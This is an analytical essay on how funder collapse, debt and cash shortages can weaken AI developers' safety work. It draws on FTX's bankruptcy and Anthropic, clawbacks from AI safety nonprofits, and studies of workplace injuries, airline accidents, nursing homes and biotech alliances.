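One reading is that FTX's failure changed nothing at Anthropic. FTX had already paid for its shares, and they carried no votes that the estate or anyone else could use. The estate demanded money back from some nonprofits that FTX had funded, but it held shares in Anthropic, and selling them was the simplest way to recover the money. This reading explains well why the bankruptcy gave nobody control over Anthropic's safety work.

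FTX's collapse removed a possible source of later funding, and Anthropic needed far more than the $500 million FTX had already invested. Bankman-Fried and the Amodeis also had ties through effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as one of the world's most serious problems. If FTX had survived, it might have invested again on terms that favoured safety. It might equally have demanded faster growth, since it was a business with customers and investors.

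The other reading is that losing FTX pushed Anthropic towards the cloud providers. The price of Google's investment gives this some support. *Why Anthropic's Founder Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* puts Google's stake at about 10% for $300 million, which implies a valuation of roughly $3 billion. FTX had invested at a valuation of $3.4 billion. Resource dependence theory would predict a lower price after the main funder failed. But the 10% is an estimate, and valuations of technology companies fell generally in 2022. The press did not report the deal until February 2023, and the talks may have begun before FTX failed.

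The longer record suggests instead that Anthropic turned to cloud companies because it needed more computing power than any investor like FTX could pay for. Amazon's $4 billion was eight times FTX's investment, and Amazon could also supply data centres. When TIME examined Anthropic's structure, Google and Amazon had together invested about $6 billion. OpenAI also turned to a cloud provider, taking $13 billion from Microsoft, but either the need for computing power or the loss of a funder could explain why. Elon Musk, its largest early individual donor, had left its board in 2018 without giving the rest of the money he had pledged, and Microsoft first invested the following year. FTX's collapse may have made Anthropic accept Google's money sooner or at a lower price, but Anthropic would probably have turned to the cloud companies anyway.

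It is impossible to tell from one case how much the collapse mattered, because there is no Anthropic whose funder survived to compare it with. The timing was also unusually lucky, since OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy and investors were soon competing to put money into AI companies. A developer that lost its main funder during a slump might have had to cut its safety research or sell itself. FTX's shares also had no votes, so the case doesn't show how a bankruptcy estate would vote. An estate with a duty to raise cash would have reason to oppose delaying a product if the delay might lower the share price.

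### If FTX had still owed the money

Suppose FTX had paid $250 million in 2022 and promised the other $250 million for 2023. Under American law, its bankruptcy estate could have asked the court for permission to reject the contract if both sides still had obligations under it. FTX did this with its sponsorship deal with the publisher of the video game League of Legends, according to the Harvard Law School Bankruptcy Roundtable (2023). It moved to reject the deal just before the new year, about seven weeks after filing for bankruptcy. The publisher also wanted to stop promoting FTX, but it needed the court's permission to do so.

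Anthropic could have faced a similar wait to learn whether the money was coming. FTX's estate would almost certainly have refused to pay, since it was supposed to raise cash and had no reason to buy more shares in a young company. Anthropic could then have claimed damages, but would have had to wait for payment along with the other creditors.

In the meantime, Anthropic would have had a $250 million gap in its budget, more than a third of all the funding it had announced. It would still have had to pay salaries and computing bills, so safety research that no contract protected would have been one of the easier things to cut. Anthropic might also have had to ask Google for $550 million instead of $300 million, with less time to look for another investor. Google could then have asked for much more than a 10% stake.

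## What happens to nonprofits when their main funder disappears?

When FTX collapsed, the nonprofits it funded lost the grants they were expecting, and its estate then asked some of them to return grants they had already spent. The estate could sell FTX's shares in Anthropic, but the nonprofits had no shares to give it. Nonprofits faced similar trouble after Bernard Madoff's investment fraud destroyed several American foundations in 2008 and after the US government withdrew most of its foreign aid in 2025.

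### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund was FTX's charity for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including research on AI risk. It opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Its staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they apologised and said the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had committed to.

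The shortage also reached groups that had never taken FTX's money. Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety work, wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it would have to consider many more applicants if FTX stopped giving, so it would fund a smaller share of them and might make some grants smaller.

### How a clawback works

A clawback is a demand by a bankrupt funder's estate for the return of money paid out before the bankruptcy. American law gives the estate two main ways to make one.

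The estate can recover a preference, which is a payment on an existing debt that leaves one creditor better off than the rest. The look-back period is 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, or a year if the recipient was an insider such as a director. Recovery doesn't require anyone to have done anything wrong. The rule exists to stop a failing company from paying its favourite creditors and leaving nothing for the others.

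Grants usually fall under fraudulent transfer law, which reaches back two years under the federal statute and often four under state law. Despite its name, the law covers both transfers a company made to cheat its creditors and transfers it made while insolvent for less than fair value, whatever its intentions.

A recipient can keep the money if it acted in good faith and gave something of value in return. Suppose that in the summer of 2022 FTX paid $1 million to a landlord and $1 million to a charity, neither of which suspected anything. The landlord provided office space worth $1 million, so it can keep the money. The charity gave FTX nothing that its creditors could use, so the estate can demand the whole sum back, even if the charity has already spent it on salaries.

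Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect gifts to charities, but it covers only gifts from people, not companies, and doesn't apply when the donor meant to defraud creditors. Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, thinks that bankruptcy law is "kind of broken" here and that extending the 1998 law to companies would have helped. Another participant in the same online discussion objected that the charity had at least got some use out of the money, while the victims had got nothing. A very short look-back period would also encourage the owners of a failing company to give its money away just before it collapses. Both objections seem to me to describe the trade-off correctly, but a small charity still bears a risk it can do little to assess.

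### What the AI safety groups repaid

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep advanced AI systems under human control, had received $1.25 million from FTX. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC said that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set it aside. ARC called the decision easy because it had spent little of the grant and other supporters were willing to fund it. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists a grant for the same amount in November 2022. ARC returned FTX's money in 2024, minus legal and administrative costs.

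Effective Ventures was more exposed because it sponsored many separate projects, which were legally part of its two charities. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, the charities paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. A law firm's investigation had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Effective Ventures then decided to turn its projects, including the careers charity 80,000 Hours, into independent organisations with the same aims.

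The Center for AI Safety had received at least $6.5 million from FTX. In October 2023, FTX's bankruptcy estate asked the court for permission to demand the center's records, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety* reports that the estate alleged the center had not responded to requests for a voluntary accounting of the money.

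Lightcone, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, had spent or committed its grants by the time FTX failed. According to a passage quoted in Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, it eventually returned about half of the money and spent another 15% on legal fees. Each $100 of FTX's grants therefore cost Lightcone about $65 after the work was done. Habryka also spent most of his energy for a year on the lawsuit, and Lightcone put off a plan for a new research institute.

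Lightcone shrank from about $8 million a year to $3 million, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. In March 2023 it also closed a shared office for people working on AI risk and related causes, a decision that a shortage of money alone would not explain. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* quotes Habryka as saying that he had been losing trust in the movement the office served, and that FTX's collapse had sharply increased his doubts.

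### The foundations that Madoff ruined

The JEHT Foundation gave away $20 million to $30 million a year, much of it for criminal justice reform, a field with few other large funders. It had no endowment and relied on yearly gifts from its founders, whose fortune Madoff managed. In December 2008, days after Madoff's arrest, JEHT stopped all grants. It also cancelled the unpaid parts of grants it had already made, according to Youth Today. The Picower Foundation had an endowment worth $950 million on paper, but it had invested nearly all of it with Madoff and also closed.

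The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Feeling the Loss* (2009) followed up with their grantees four months later.

| Nonprofit | Money lost | Cuts by April 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights First | $1.05m a year | 11 of 68 staff; more than 20% of the next year's budget |
| Human Rights Watch | $550,000 grant | 12 of 270 staff |
| American Civil Liberties Union | $1.5m over four years | 36 jobs, a tenth of its national staff |
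| Center for Reproductive Rights | About $600,000 a year | 5% of a $10m budget |
| Jewish Outreach Institute | $200,000, or 15% of its budget | 1 of 12 staff; salaries frozen |
| Equal Justice Initiative | $1.5m over three years | 53 of 73 identified cases left without funding |

Madoff's fraud was only one cause of these cuts, because the recession was reducing donations at the same time. The American Civil Liberties Union lost $375,000 a year in grants, or about $10,000 for each job it cut, so most of those job cuts must have had another cause. Lost grants account for at most half of the fall in Human Rights First's budget.

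The Equal Justice Initiative (EJI), an Alabama charity that represents prisoners, is a clearer case. JEHT provided nearly 25% of its annual budget, according to EJI, but the cancelled grant would have covered 85% of one programme, which challenged life sentences without parole for people sentenced at 13 or 14. The charity tried to keep its 20 active cases going but could not afford to take on the other 53, so the prisoners it had not yet begun to represent lost the most.

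Other foundations replaced some of the money. The Vera Institute of Justice had expected nearly $2 million from JEHT in 2009 and received $200,000 from another foundation for one of the affected programmes. Picower had spent more than $4 million a year on seven scientists with unusual ideas about Parkinson's disease, and four of them got emergency grants of $75,000 each. Few other funders wanted to pay for this research, which is why it had needed Picower and why it was hard to rescue.

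The Equal Justice Initiative nevertheless kept its aim. In 2012 its director, Bryan Stevenson, won *Miller v. Alabama*, in which the US Supreme Court banned mandatory life sentences without parole for crimes committed before age 18. We can't infer from its survival that most grantees recovered, because successful charities are easier to remember than those that closed.

### The withdrawal of American aid

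The US Agency for International Development no longer existed by 1 July 2025, after the government cancelled 83% of its programmes, according to Eco-Business' *How international aid groups are dealing with the pain*. About half of the agency's funding had gone through nongovernmental organisations. The government stopped paying for political reasons, not because it had run out of money, and many grantees had to stop work within days.

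The International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES) sent a survey to about 740 groups working on democracy and governance that spring, and 125 answered. IFES's *Assessing the Impact of Foreign Aid Rollbacks on Civil Society* (2025) reports that 98 of the 125 had lost part of their budget because of the American cuts. In response to cuts by the United States and other governments, 86 had reduced programmes or services, 51 had laid off staff and 47 had cut pay. Eleven had stopped operating entirely. New money reached 109 of the groups, but only 5% of respondents said that it mostly made up for their losses.

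Some groups had almost no time to choose what to cut. Yo' Care, a local health organisation, dismissed or furloughed all but four of its 53 staff overnight, according to Devex's *Like a big funeral*. Five tons of its health supplies were stranded in clinics for weeks.

In the first weeks of the aid cuts, 60% of about 700 respondents told Accountability Lab, a nonprofit that works on open government, that they expected to close within six months. Accountability Lab's *New data on aid cuts* reports that by October, 38% of respondents to a later survey said they were at risk of closing, up from 28% in the previous round. One in five had a month of money left. These figures don't show how many groups closed. People in a crisis may overestimate the danger, but organisations that have closed are unlikely to fill in a survey.

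There is less evidence on whether the survivors changed their aims. Accountability Lab's *One Year On* (2026) lists "mandate drift" among its key findings, meaning that organisations move away from their original purpose to survive. In Ukraine, nonprofits have turned to European donors and increasingly have to earn their own income, according to hmh.news' *How Ukrainian NGOs Survive After the Closure of USAID*. A nonprofit that sells training may still believe in its mission but spend more of its time on work that customers will pay for.

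The quality of a nonprofit's work can fall even when its mission stays the same, and a donor reading a list of its programmes would not see the decline. Some groups told IFES that they now relied on temporary or contract workers, who did poorer work, and that they could no longer plan for the long term.

### Why several funders help less than expected

Adding sources of income can make a nonprofit less dependent on its main funder, but it can also create new kinds of dependence. Karen Froelich argued in *Diversification of Revenue Strategies*, a 1999 review of research on nonprofit funding, that each source brings its own demands. Private donations tend to be unpredictable and can pull a nonprofit towards its donors' interests. Government money is steadier but brings more paperwork and standard procedures. Froelich found less evidence than critics expected that commercial income displaced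 nonprofits' goals.

*The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Nonprofit Financial Health*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Hung and Hager, pooled 296 effects from 40 studies and found a small positive association between diverse income and financial health. Another meta-analysis that year, by Lu, Lin and Wang, treated financial capacity (roughly the resources a nonprofit has to work with) separately from vulnerability to a financial shock. More funders could make a nonprofit less vulnerable without giving it any more to spend, and neither measure covers whether it kept to its mission.

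One reason for the weak effect is that funders often fail together. Suppose a nonprofit has four equal funders, each with a 10% chance of stopping in a given year. If those chances are independent, it has a 34% chance of losing at least one funder but only a 0.01% chance of losing all four. If all four keep their money with the same fraudulent manager, the chance of losing all four is still 10%.

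The aid cuts were closer to the second case. Of the 125 groups that IFES surveyed, 99 had received American government money and 97 had received money from another government, so many had both. Then 52 lost funding from other governments as well. Only 30% had a non-government funder.

Before FTX failed, Lightcone had three main funders: FTX, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. After the failure, Open Philanthropy's main donor stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone, apparently because of concerns about reputation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund remained, but one of its backers had helped advance $1.7 million for the FTX settlement, and Lightcone agreed to repay much of it by giving up half of its future grants for a time. Lightcone very roughly estimated that these changes left it with a sixth of its earlier funding.

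An organisation can also have diverse income while each of its programmes depends on one funder. If four funders give equal amounts, each to a different programme, the organisation's Herfindahl index is 0.25, but each programme's index is 1. This was common among JEHT's grantees. JEHT's president told the Sun Journal that it was often the only funder of a project it supported. The Equal Justice Initiative's 25% and 85% show the same gap.

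Having more funders also means more applications and reports, which take staff time away from the work. Reserves may be more useful in a sudden crisis, provided the nonprofit is free to spend them on anything. One respondent to ICVA's *The Impacts of the US Funding Suspension* (2025), or to a related ICVA survey, said that groups without savings or unrestricted money had nothing to carry them through, a description that could fit most small aid groups.

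ICVA is an international network of aid organisations.

### What carries over to AI developers

Unlike these nonprofits, AI developers earn revenue from products and can sell shares to investors who expect a profit. Anthropic replaced FTX within months for that reason. An investor's bankruptcy is also less likely than a donor's to lead to a clawback, because a developer that issues shares at a fair price has given value for the money.

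But developers can also lose support from several funders at once. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA all have large investments in AI, so a general fall in AI share prices could make them all more cautious.

The Equal Justice Initiative's programme resembles a safety team more than a whole developer. A safety team usually has one funder, the company, even if the company has many investors. Its work brings in little direct revenue, and few outsiders would pay for it if the company stopped. The nonprofit cases suggest that managers would protect work already under way and drop projects that had not started. For a developer, that could mean finishing the tests on the next model while cancelling research meant for models two years away.

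Developers may also find it easier than charities to change their aims. A charity for prisoners has staff and donors who joined because of its mission, and it has little else to offer. A developer can move a safety researcher to a commercial product within a week, without closing a programme or announcing a layoff.

A nonprofit's collapse affects a developer's safety commitments more directly when the nonprofit tests the developer's models. ARC's evaluations team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release in March 2023, four months after FTX failed. Without ARC's other supporters, OpenAI could have lost an outside tester even though its own funding was intact.

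## Do debt and cash shortages make firms take more safety risks?

A developer can face financial pressure even while all its funders are still paying. It may have borrowed so much that its owners have little left to lose, or it may have too little cash to survive delaying a product. Nobody has enough data on AI developers to measure how either problem affects safety, but economists have data from other industries on workplace injuries, product recalls, plane accidents and nursing home deaths.

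### How debt can make a gamble attractive

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested in a company but don't have to pay its debts. If an accident costs more than the company is worth, the company's lenders and the accident victims bear the rest.

Suppose a developer has assets worth $200 million and a model that is ready to sell. Releasing the model now would earn $100 million but carry a 10% chance of an accident costing $300 million. Delaying it for more safety tests would earn $80 million, with no chance of an accident.

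If the developer has no debt, a release leaves its owners with 300 if nothing goes wrong and 0 after an accident, or 270 on average. A delay guarantees them 280, so they delay.

Now suppose the developer owes 150. A release leaves the owners with 150 if nothing goes wrong and still 0 after an accident, for an average of 135. A delay leaves them with 130, so they will now release the model, although neither the model nor the risk has changed. The lenders would get 150 back after a delay but can expect only 135 from a release, so releasing makes the owners 5 better off and the lenders 15 worse off.

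With a debt of D, the owners do better from a release when

0.9 × (300 − D) > 280 − D

which simplifies to D > 100. Each extra unit of debt costs the owners a full unit if they delay, because they always repay it. It costs them only 0.9 on average if they release, because one time in ten the company has nothing left to repay it with. Delay starts out 10 ahead and loses 0.1 of that lead with each unit of debt.

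| Debt | Owners expect from release | Owners expect from delay | Owners' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 280 | Delay |
| 50 | 225 | 230 | Delay |
| 100 | 180 | 180 | Either |
| 150 | 135 | 130 | Release |

How much debt it takes to make the owners release depends on the chance of an accident and on competition. If the chance of an accident were 20%, the owners would release only if debt exceeded 200. If it were 5%, they would release even with no debt, since they could expect 285. A debt of 150 therefore changes the decision only when the chance of an accident is between about 7% and 13%. If a rival were about to launch a similar model and a delay would earn only 70, owners with no debt would be indifferent between releasing and waiting, and any debt would make them prefer release.

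More assets give owners less reason to gamble. A developer with assets of 400 could pay for the accident, and its debt would have to pass 300 before the owners preferred to gamble. When Anthropic went public, its debt was less than 1% of the value of its shares, so its loans gave its owners almost no reason to gamble. Its much larger commitments to buy computing power could have an effect similar to that of large debts if its revenue stopped growing.

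### When a company can't afford to wait

A company with no loans can make the same choice. Suppose the developer has to pay wages and rent next month and would need an emergency loan to do so if it delayed the model. If the interest and fees on that loan come to 15, delay is worth 265 and release is worth 270. The owners would still release the model, even though they would bear the whole cost of an accident.

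Safety spending is easy to cut when money is tight. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that its benefits arrive slowly and that serious accidents are rare, so managers struggle to show investors what the money achieved. Companies generally don't track how much they spend on safety. A company short of cash may turn down a safety measure that would more than pay for itself, because the savings would come too late.

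The remedies for debt and cash shortages can conflict. If a developer used all its cash to repay its loans, its owners would have more to lose in an accident, but the developer would be less able to afford a delay.

### Lenders as a brake on risk

A lender has little to gain from a gamble because its repayment is fixed. In the example, it loses 15 on average if the developer releases the model.

Lenders can also anticipate this. A lender that expects a 10% chance of getting nothing back will ask for about 167 in return for lending 150. The owners can then expect only 120 from an early release, compared with the 130 they would have had if they had convinced the lender that they would wait. So the owners themselves may want to accept a loan condition (a covenant) that rules out an early release.

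Whether such a covenant protects anyone else depends on who loses money in an accident. So far the accident has destroyed the developer's own value. Suppose instead that it does 300 worth of harm to other people, who sue. A lender whose loan is secured on particular assets, such as a data centre, is normally paid before them. The lender would take its 150 from the 300 the developer had left, and the victims would get the other 150, half of what they were owed. Because this lender is repaid in full whether or not the accident happens, it has no financial reason to forbid the release.

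Many covenants concern only the borrower's finances. For example, a company may have to keep its short-term assets above a set multiple of its short-term debts. *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) studied 2,049 American companies with covenants like this between 2000 and 2017. A company just below the required level is much like one just above it, except that its lender can now threaten to demand early repayment. In the year after a company fell below the required level, accidents rose by 22% and total safety penalties by 83%.

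Chatterjee and colleagues counted enforcement actions by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, so their figures partly depend on where inspectors went. They found the increase only at companies with no credit rating or with very high debt, and it was smaller where more workers belonged to unions. A lender can demand lower costs and leave managers to decide where to cut, so the lenders probably didn't ask for less safety. Earlier research that Chatterjee and colleagues cite found that companies employed 10% fewer people in the year after breaking a covenant, which would leave more work for those who stayed.

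Other covenants address harm to outsiders. Shushu Jiang, an accounting researcher at the National University of Singapore, and three co-authors found that 42% of the loans they examined had at least one environmental covenant. In about half of those loans, the environmental covenants only required the borrower to disclose problems. Borrowers with environmental covenants cut their toxic releases by more in states where regulators inspected factories and punished violations more often, but financial covenants had no such effect.

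In 1996 Congress reduced secured lenders' liability for cleaning up polluted sites. A federal appeals court covering Alabama, Florida and Georgia had ruled in 1990 that a secured lender might have to pay for a cleanup if it could influence how the borrower treated the environment. A cleanup cost $30 million on average in 1995. After Congress overrode the ruling, only lenders that actually influenced the borrower's day-to-day business were liable.

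*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) compared factories in those three states with factories elsewhere before and after the change. Pollution on the factories' own sites rose by 13.7% relative to the others, and the factories became 17.5% more likely to break an environmental rule. They also did 37% less work to make their production cleaner. Production didn't change, and neither did air pollution, which the cleanup law didn't cover. This suggests that lenders had been restraining their borrowers and then stopped. The increase in pollution was larger at companies with more debt, where lenders had more influence, and for the most toxic chemicals.

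A lender can make a borrower safer, but the lenders in Bellon's study did so because they might have had to pay. An AI developer's lenders would need a similar reason to care about harm to outsiders.

### Injuries at work

Much of the direct evidence on money and safety comes from workplace injuries, which are common enough to count. Cohn and Wardlaw matched government injury records with company accounts for 25,380 workplaces of 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6% higher than average, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher.

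These estimates compare each workplace with itself in other years, so they don't just reflect some workplaces always being more dangerous than others. More injuries also followed higher debt, but injuries were unrelated to later debt, so it is less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing. The results for cash were weaker, because companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this relation disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself.

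They therefore looked for events that had changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 law let American companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Credit became hard to get in 2007 and 2008, when some companies happened to have a lot of debt to renew. Changes in the oil price gave oil companies more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

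| Event | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax cut | 8.7% fewer | Less certain when compared only within the same industry |
| 2007–08 credit crisis | 11.9% more | The companies with debt due already differed from the others |
| Oil price changes | 8.4% fewer when cash flow rose | Only 19 oil companies |

The percentages are for a change in cash flow equal to 14.6% of a company's assets. The tax cut and the crisis moved cash flow by only about 30% of that amount, so the actual changes in injuries were much smaller. Each of the three comparisons has a different flaw that could explain its result, but it would be a coincidence if all three flaws biased the results in the same direction.

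Limited liability can't explain much of this. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated very roughly that an extra injury cost a company about $99,000. The companies in that calculation had average assets of $3.6 billion, so a few more injuries would not have bankrupted them. Their owners were losing money on the injuries, so a shortage of cash, or of managers' attention, is a better explanation.

An older study, by Filer and Golbe in 2003, found the opposite, that companies with more debt committed fewer workplace safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, that the study didn't compare each workplace with itself over time, and that a company could make work more dangerous without breaking a rule. The last objection is less convincing now because Chatterjee and colleagues also counted enforcement actions and found more of them, although they studied companies that had just broken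 a covenant.

Companies with plenty of money can also neglect safety. In 2005, when BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Federal investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

### Pressure to meet a target

Some of the pressure comes from earnings targets. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found that injury rates were about 12% higher at companies whose profits had just met or barely beaten stock market analysts' forecasts, according to their summary in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Their sample covered 868 companies and 35,350 yearly workplace records, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

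Companies that missed their forecasts had lower injury rates than those that just met them, so a shortage of money alone doesn't explain the pattern. Managers who are slightly short of a target can still reach it by cutting training or asking people to work faster, and Caskey and Ozel found signs of both. The link between just meeting forecasts and higher injury rates was weaker where unions were strong, where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

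Investors' attention isn't always harmful. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Analysts' questions may encourage safety in general, while their forecasts may tempt a company that is about to fall just short of them to neglect safety. Anthropic is now a public company, so it has quarterly forecasts to meet.

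### Recalls and plane accidents

Financial trouble can also affect customers. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or at greater risk of failing, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. To check that bad management hadn't caused both the debt and the defects, they used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries, and the result held.

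Recalls are an imperfect measure because a company has some choice about when to admit a defect. If companies short of cash delay recalls, Kini and colleagues have underestimated the problem.

Plane accidents are harder to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the profits of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their accidents the next year. When profit before interest and taxes was 7.6 percentage points higher as a share of revenue, airlines had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. Chance alone would produce a relation this strong about 7% of the time, but the relation was stronger and more certain when Rose compared each airline with itself over time.

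Small airlines accounted for most of the effect. Rose also counted less serious events, such as near collisions, and found that each additional percentage point of profit at small airlines was associated with 4% to 8% fewer of them. At large airlines, she found no clear relation between profit and accidents, and higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. She suggests that regulators may watch large airlines more closely, or that large airlines can raise money more easily. The biggest AI developers can also raise money easily, but no regulator inspects them the way aviation authorities inspect airlines.

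Her measures of debt gave mixed results. At small airlines, reported incidents rose when the airline could cover its interest payments more easily, the reverse of what the theory predicts. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, a 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than their assets were worth. This fits the worked example, since the owners of such an airline have little left to lose.

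BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes later research by Madsen on 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent level. Each 10% gap between an airline's profits and its goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. An airline far below its goal was therefore safer than one that nearly met it, which contradicts the idea that less money always means less safety.

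Madsen studied planes, and Caskey and Ozel studied mostly factories and warehouses, but both found that the danger is greatest when a small saving could make the difference between success and failure. Madsen doesn't think managers consciously decide to give up safety to meet a financial target. If AI developers follow the same pattern, one just short of a revenue target that would release its next funding may be more tempted to shorten a test than one with no hope of reaching it.

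### Nursing homes that private equity bought

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, aiming to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened to patients when these firms bought American nursing homes. Its data covered 1,674 homes bought in 128 deals between 2000 and 2017, and 4.2 million short-stay patients.

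In a direct comparison, deaths during the stay or in the next 90 days rose by only 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%. But the nursing homes owned by private equity had also started to admit healthier patients, which made them look safer than they were. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by using the distance from patients' homes, since patients tend to go to the nearest nursing home. By this method, going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised the death rate by 11%. The version published in a journal in 2024 has the same estimate.

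Debt may have been part of the cause. Interest payments more than tripled after the purchases, and quality fell mostly in homes with larger liabilities. Nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, spent 3% less time per patient. But private equity also brings new managers, shorter horizons and stronger profit incentives, and the data can't separate their effects from those of debt. Government programmes also pay about 75% of a typical nursing home's income, and families find it hard to judge the care, so a home can get worse without losing much business.

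Researchers disagree about how general the result is. A study of five chains in Ohio, which also corrected for distance, found little evidence of worse care, though it didn't look at deaths. Another found that private equity owners provided more nursing where homes faced more competition and less where there was little. By contrast, a 2021 Weill Cornell study found that residents of private equity homes were 11.1% more likely to need an emergency room, according to Healthcare Brew's *As private equity firms buy up nursing homes* (2025). La Forgia and McDevitt's *How Should We Assess Quality of Health Care Services* (2025) reviewed research across health care and concluded that private equity has no uniformly good or bad effect on quality.

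The strongest reason to doubt that debt makes firms less safe comes from research on workplace injuries. A later study by Cohn, Wardlaw and Nicole Nestoriak found that injury rates fell significantly after private equity buyouts, even though such deals usually add debt. They argue that a company no longer has to satisfy the stock market every quarter once it is privately owned. If they are right, the relief from quarterly targets can outweigh the pressure of extra debt. Workers can also see dangers and complain about them, which confused or very ill patients can't do as well.

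### When the harm is rare, large and uninsured

All of these studies measure harm that companies or regulators can count every year. An AI developer's worst accident might have no precedent and might do more damage than the developer could pay for. Suppose the chance of an accident in the worked example is only 1% but the cost is 10,000, fifty times the developer's assets.

Owners with no debt can now expect 297 from a release and 280 from a delay, so they release the model, even though the release is worth only 200 when the harm to everyone is counted. The owners can lose at most 300 in the accident, and other people bear the remaining 9,700. Limited liability creates this incentive without any borrowing, so a developer's low debt is weak evidence that its owners have enough financial reason to prevent a catastrophe.

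Lenders would be a weak safeguard against this kind of harm. If an AI developer failed to repay, its lender would most obviously claim its chips and data centres, which would be undamaged if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. Stamolampros, an airline safety researcher at Leeds University Business School, points out that even an airline, which loses a plane in a crash, bears much less than the full cost to society.

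The findings on cash and targets apply better to AI developers. As with the safety spending that Cohn and Wardlaw describe, the benefits of testing a model and researching how to control it come late and are hard to see, since a prevented disaster can't be observed. AI developers also mostly lack the protections that Caskey and Ozel found. Few AI researchers belong to unions, and workers' compensation gives a developer no reason to protect people it doesn't employ.

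The size of the effects is harder to apply to AI developers. Most estimates for ordinary companies lie between about 5% and 22%. If financial pressure raised a 1% chance of an accident by 12%, the chance would become 1.12%. This would add less than 0.4 units to the expected harm if the accident caused 300 units of harm, but 12 units if it caused 10,000.

But the risk of a rare disaster may not follow the rate of everyday injuries. An independent panel that examined BP's American refineries after the Texas City explosion found that the company had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that its processes were safe. An AI developer could likewise get better at stopping everyday misuse of its models while cutting research on dangers that haven't appeared yet.

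Insurance could in principle make the owners take the whole cost of an accident into account. An insurer that would have to pay 10,000 after an accident would charge at least 100 to cover a release with a 1% chance of one. The release would then be worth 200 to the owners, so they would wait. They wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because most of the loss would fall on other people, so a law would have to require it.

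The insurer would also need to know the chance of an accident. If it were 0.1%, the premium would be about 10 and the owners would release the model after all, but if it were above 0.2%, they would not. Aviation insurers can estimate this chance from millions of flights, but an AI insurer and a developer could disagree tenfold about the premium, and neither would have the accident records to settle it.

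## Do biotech firms short of money give up control to larger partners?

A developer that runs short of money can cut its safety spending or let a richer company make some of its decisions in return for cash. Small biotech companies have made that trade with pharmaceutical companies since at least the 1970s, and economists have studied hundreds of the contracts.

Biotech is probably the closest parallel to AI development. A biotech company spends years on research before it has anything to sell, only a few large companies can pay for the later stages, and the product can kill people. Nicholson, Danzon and McCullough report in *Biotech-Pharmaceutical Alliances as a Signal of Asset and Firm Quality* that biotech companies raised $6.2 billion from alliances with pharmaceutical companies in 1998, three times what they raised by selling shares.

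The comparison with AI developers fails for safety testing. Regulators must approve a drug's human trials and then its sale. Conter and Ion (2025) describe how each phase of trials assesses safety and effectiveness before the next begins. A pharmaceutical company that pressed its partner to skip a safety trial would end up with a drug it couldn't sell. An AI developer's investors have no such reason to hold back, because American law doesn't generally require a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

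Regulation also makes small companies need outside money for longer, since they have to pay their staff while they wait for regulators. The American law firm Troutman Pepper Locke describes companies short of cash turning to licensing deals as reviews slow at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Compulsory testing of AI models could also make small developers need outside money for longer.

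### What the larger partner gets

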